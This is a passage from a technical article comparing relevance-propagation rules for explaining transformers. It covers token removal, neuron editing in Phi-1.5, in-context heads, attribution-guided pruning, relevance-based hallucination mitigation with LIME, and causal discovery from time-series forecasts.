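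The largest language model in any direct comparison of the two rules is still Mixtral 8x7b, from 2023. It is not yet known whether the results carry over to much larger models or to prompts of many thousands of tokens.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers remove a token. Achtibat and colleagues set its embedding to zero, while You and colleagues mask it in attention for their leave-one-out scores. The worked head from earlier shows how different these are. Suppose the query comes from a third token and the model has no biases, so that a zeroed embedding gives a key and a value of zero:

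| Token removed | Output after zeroing | Output after masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Token 1 (value 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Token 2 (value 2) | 3 | 4 |

A zeroed token still takes part in the softmax with a score of zero, and its value of zero pulls the weighted average toward zero. Masking removes the token from the softmax, so its attention goes to the other tokens. Zeroing token 2 therefore lowers the output, while masking it raises the output. Both AttnLRP and the frozen rule give token 2 positive relevance, which agrees with the zeroing result and contradicts the masking result.

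Zeroing can be expected to suit AttnLRP in particular, because AttnLRP's softmax rule compares each score with zero, whereas masking sets the score to minus infinity. Zeroing an embedding roughly matches the rule's comparison, at least in the first layer. AttnLRP's extra relevance on the keys therefore describes a change that occurs under zeroing but not under masking. The published results fit this account but don't prove it, because the studies also used different models and tasks. No one has yet run both kinds of removal on the same model with both rules.

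The results also depend on what each test measures. The removal test measures how well a ranking works as tokens are removed together, while leave-one-out measures how accurately it reflects the effect of deleting one token from an otherwise intact text. These criteria diverge in long reviews with many redundant words, which may be why the late layers of BERT gave opposite results on IMDB. Tests with known answers depend mostly on which token is ranked first, so one special token in that position can decide the result.

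The type of model matters at least as much. AttnLRP's large gains all come from models with gated layers or routers, and those components account for part of each gain. Where attention is the only difference, AttnLRP does modestly better on Flan-T5, better at finding subjects in BERT, worse at the same task in GPT-2, and about as well in vision transformers.

For a Llama-type model, the evidence favours AttnLRP's full set of rules, and the half-split rule in the gated layers is worth using even with frozen attention. For image classification with a standard vision transformer, freezing attention loses very little faithfulness and needs less computation. For GPT-2, the evidence favours freezing but comes from a single task.

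To find out what would happen without a particular word, it is often simplest to delete the word and rerun the model, since this gives an exact answer for that kind of deletion. Relevance propagation is worth using on long prompts, or when someone needs the relevance of components inside the model. The scores above hardly matter for queries and keys, because the frozen rule assigns them no relevance.

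On an untested model, it makes sense to run both rules on a few hundred examples, since their gradient versions differ by only a few lines of code. The comparison should use the same rules in the feed-forward and normalisation layers, report results with and without the start-of-text token, and remove tokens in the way that matches the question the explanation has to answer.

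## What the rules are used for in language models

Relevance propagation assigns a value to every quantity between the output and the input, so researchers also use it to find the neurons, attention heads and weights behind a prediction. A component's relevance depends only on the layers between it and the output, so the choice of attention rule matters only where the component affects the output through later attention layers. In published work, researchers rarely check whether the query-key path changed the result, but it is often possible to work out where it could have.

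### Editing neurons in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons that store facts in Phi-1.5, a small language model. Each feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. When a neuron between the two matrices is active, the layer adds that neuron's row of the second matrix to the token's vector. Comparing the row with the vocabulary shows which next tokens the neuron promotes.

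Given "The ice bear lives in the", the model predicted "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17, whose row of weights promotes "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing", was among the most relevant neurons. Achtibat and colleagues collected the Wikipedia sentences on which it was most active, which were about cold temperatures. They then propagated relevance back from the neuron, instead of from an output logit, to see which words had activated it.

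Achtibat and colleagues applied the same procedure to "Children love to eat sugar and" and found neuron 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words for sweets. They then switched off neuron 3948 and strongly amplified neuron 5687. Given "Ice bears live in the", the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which they associate with dryness and sand, changed the continuation to "desert".

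These edits show that the neurons can push the output in the direction expected from their rows. They are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on neuron 3948 to predict "Arctic", because a strong enough push towards sweets might override the original answer by itself. A better test of the ranking would switch off highly relevant neurons one at a time, over many prompts, and compare the drop in the logit with the drop from switching off randomly chosen neurons.

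Achtibat and colleagues did not repeat the edit with frozen attention, but freezing the attention weights would probably have led to the same neuron. Its row promotes "Arctic" directly, so if it is active at the last token, relevance can reach it along the skip connections without passing through attention. Phi-1.5's feed-forward layers have no gates, so the two rules differ only in attention. The query-key path could matter more for explaining why the neuron became active, since that relevance has to pass through the earlier attention layers.

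### Finding the heads that answer a question

A language model can take an answer from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, used AttnLRP to find the attention heads responsible for each in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model a question with a passage that contained a false answer, and explained the false answer when the model gave it. They also asked questions without a passage and explained the correct answers. In each case, the score of head $h$ was the positive relevance at its output, summed over tokens $j$ and components $p$:

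$$S^h = \sum_{j,p} \max\big(R_{O^h_{jp}},\, 0\big) .$$

The heads were ranked by their average score with the passage relative to their score without it. The top 100 were called "in-context heads" and the bottom 100 "parametric heads".

When Kahardipraja and colleagues removed 20 of these heads from Llama, recall, which measures how much of the correct answer appears in the response, fell by 14% to 64%. When they removed 100, it fell by 44% to 69%. These ranges cover both kinds of heads and two datasets, only one of which was used to choose the heads. Removing random heads had almost no effect. Removing 20 in-context heads did about as much damage as removing 100 heads chosen by their attention weights.

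Kahardipraja and colleagues then divided up the in-context heads. For each head, they added up the positive relevance of its attention weights on the question and, separately, on the answer in the passage. They called the heads with the highest question totals task heads and those with the highest answer totals retrieval heads.

To test the task heads, they recorded the heads' outputs while the model read a question about one person, then inserted these outputs while it read another person's biography with no question. The model usually answered the missing question. To test the retrieval heads, they hid the title of a poem in a biography and raised the heads' attention weights on it, which made the model copy the title. The table gives recall in percent:

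| Model | Task heads | Random heads, same test | Retrieval heads | Random heads, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 94.8 | 18.0 | 93.5 | 15.9 |
| Mistral | 88.5 | 9.5 | 97.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 88.0 | 7.5 | 87.4 | 3.9 |

The parametric heads had a weaker effect. Inserting their outputs made the model attribute one person's details to another with a recall of 44% on Mistral and 35% on Gemma, compared with 13% and 7% for random heads.

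This is much better evidence than the neuron edit, but it does not show that the query-key path was necessary. Each head's score uses the relevance at the head's output, which is computed before relevance is propagated through the head's own softmax. The relevance of an attention weight is also computed before that step. With ε at zero, it is half of the relevance that the frozen-attention rule passes through that weight to the value. A program that freezes the attention weights could record this amount for each pair of tokens and rank the pairs in the same order, provided that the same relevance arrives at the head. The two rules can therefore give different head scores or pair rankings only because of differences in later layers.

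Those later layers could well matter for task heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that relevance on the question peaks in the middle layers and relevance on the answer in later ones. A task head might work by shaping the query that a later retrieval head uses to find the answer. The frozen-attention rule sends no relevance back through the query, so it should assign too little relevance to such task heads. Retrieval heads that copy the answer into the output should score well under either rule. The main comparisons are with random heads and with heads chosen by attention weight, so they don't test this prediction.

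A backward pass may be unnecessary for finding where a copied answer came from. AttnLRP's most relevant token was the right one in 98% of cases on Llama, 99% on Mistral and 96% on Gemma. A weighted average of the retrieval heads' attention weights, which needs only the forward pass, reached 97%, 96% and 84%. However, those heads were chosen partly by using AttnLRP.

### Queries, keys and pruning

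Unlike the frozen-attention rule, AttnLRP can assign relevance to queries and keys. Summing this relevance for a head gives an estimate of how much the output depends on where the head attends, as opposed to the information it reads there. Tracing a query back to the earlier heads that shaped it would be a direct way to look for the link between task heads and retrieval heads.

Softmax saturation makes query-key relevance less useful for ranking heads, because the ranking would favour heads that spread their attention over heads that concentrate it on a few tokens. A low score does not show that a query is unimportant, and replacing the query and rerunning the model is a safer check.

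The same weakness affects pruning, which removes the parts of a model that contribute least. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) average the relevance of each component, which can be as small as a single weight, over a set of reference texts and remove the components with the lowest averages. One backward pass per text scores every component.

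The reference texts determine what the method is used for. With general text from Wikipedia or the web, it compresses the model. With examples of a single task, it leaves a circuit, the part of the model needed for that task. One such task is to complete "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Pruning continues while performance on the task stays above a threshold. To correct unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, Hatefi and colleagues compare relevances on toxic and ordinary text and remove the components that matter mainly for the toxic text. They report that their method can shrink Llama and OPT models substantially with little loss of performance.

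The choice of attention rule strongly affects pruning. A natural score for a weight is the amount of relevance that passes through it. Under the frozen-attention rule, no relevance passes through the matrices that produce queries and keys, so every weight in them scores zero. Pruning by a single ranking of the whole model would then remove all of these weights before any weight with positive relevance, and heads without them would spread their attention evenly over the tokens. Ranking each matrix separately would not help, because all the weights in these matrices would tie.

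AttnLRP can at least rank the query and key weights, but pruning by this ranking may still remove the weights of saturated heads too early. Averaging signed relevances over texts can also cause early removal. If a weight receives 3 units on half the texts and −3 on the other half, its average is zero, so pruning removes it before a weight that always receives 0.1.

Hatefi and colleagues build on both the original LRP and AttnLRP, so anyone who reuses their scores should check which attention rule the code applies. Those who prune with frozen attention should exclude the query and key matrices or score them another way.

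### Steering models away from hallucination

Relevance can also help detect answers that the input does not support. *LRP4RAG* (2024) does this for models that answer from retrieved documents. One version trains a classifier on the relevances, and another uses them to shorten the context before checking whether the answer is consistent with it. Neither use requires the relevances to be faithful, since a classifier can use any pattern that tends to accompany hallucination.

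*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses relevance to change the answer itself. Its method, LIME (unrelated to an older explanation method of the same name), assumes that models which handle images or sound hallucinate when they rely too much on text. Before generating each token, it adds small adjustments to the keys and values in every layer. It chooses them to minimise

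$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} \log \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/\tau}} + \lambda\, D ,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of image or sound tokens, $k$ runs over all input tokens, and $R$ is the relevance under AttnLRP. The first term favours relevance on the image or sound. The second, $D$, measures how far the adjustments change the model's next-token probabilities, and λ sets its weight. The temperature τ is 0.1. LIME normally takes seven optimisation steps per token and then discards the adjustments. Each step needs second derivatives, because the relevances already come from a gradient.

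On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. POPE normally asks about present and absent objects equally often. If so, the published scores on its hardest questions imply that correct rejections of absent objects rose from 75% to 92% and correct answers about present objects from 77% to 79%, so the model did not simply say yes more often.

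A newer model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, had less room to improve and went from 92.2% to 93.9% on a version of the test with different pictures. The method also raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 56.2% to 63.4% on questions about which sounds a clip contains. When LLaVA described pictures freely, the share of sentences with an invented object fell from 52% to 43%, but the share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75% to 72%.

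To check that relevance caused the improvement, LIME's developers changed which tokens the objective favoured and kept the other settings the same. These are LLaVA's accuracies on questions about objects that were in the picture:

| Objective | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% |
| Raise relevance of random tokens | 83.4% |
| Raise relevance of all image tokens | 90.4% |
| Raise relevance of the object's region | 92.1% |
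| Lower relevance of all image tokens | 82.7% |
| Lower relevance of the object's region | 79.8% |

The order is what we would expect if the relevances pointed to evidence the model can use. This is more convincing than the finding that relevance moved towards the image, because LIME optimises for that shift. The developers explain the shift by conservation, arguing that relevance gained by some tokens must come from others. But the total is not fixed under AttnLRP's softmax rule, because changing the keys also changes how much relevance the softmax absorbs.

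Adjusting only the keys or only the values improved accuracy, and adjusting both worked best. Keys act only through the attention weights, so changing those weights evidently helps. But the objective might not need relevance from the query-key path. Under the frozen-attention rule, a token's relevance still depends on its attention weight, because that weight multiplies its value. One could hold the weights constant while computing the relevances and let them vary while adjusting the keys. Running LIME this way would show whether the softmax rule contributes anything, but the developers did not compare propagation rules.

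### Recovering causes from forecasts

The rules also apply to transformers that forecast time series, which use the same architecture as language models. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) train a small transformer to predict the next values of several variables from their past values. They compute the relevance of each past value to each prediction, average its absolute value over many samples, and keep the few highest-scoring past values as the causes of each variable.

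The theory behind this concerns derivatives. Wang and colleagues prove that a past value directly causes a variable exactly when the variable's probability distribution, given the whole past, is sensitive to that value. The proof assumes, among other things, that causes act with a delay, that the model's input reaches far enough back, and that hidden variables do not create misleading dependencies. If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, it is enough to check whether the derivative of the ideal forecast with respect to the past value is ever nonzero.

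They tested the method on simulated data with known causes. The F1 score combines the share of reported causes that are real with the share of real causes found, and a perfect result scores 1:

| Simulated data | Transformer with relevance | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 25 variables | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Nonlinear, 25 variables | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Nonlinear, 50 variables | 0.59 | 0.50 |
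| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The transformer has no advantage on linear data, where simpler methods suffice, but does better on these nonlinear systems. Hidden variables sharply lower its score, which fell from 0.95 to 0.60 on a linear system with ten of them.

Attention does not seem essential to these results. Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network often did about as well when they read out its gradients in the same way. On a medical dataset, a simple two-layer network scored 0.87 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.72 for the transformer. Raw attention weights were a poor guide to the causes in a four-layer transformer, but a much more accurate one in a one-layer model.

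Plain gradients are the natural comparison, because the theorem is about derivatives and AttnLRP alters them. Suppose a past value contributes +1 through the value path and −1 through the query-key path, so it has no net effect. In a single attention layer, AttnLRP halves the first contribution once and the second twice, leaving 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the past value could look like a cause.

The frozen-attention rule has the opposite weakness and can miss a real cause. If one variable determines which of two others drives the target, a transformer might represent that variable only in its queries and keys, and the rule would then give it no relevance. Simulated data with this structure would be a good test of all three methods.
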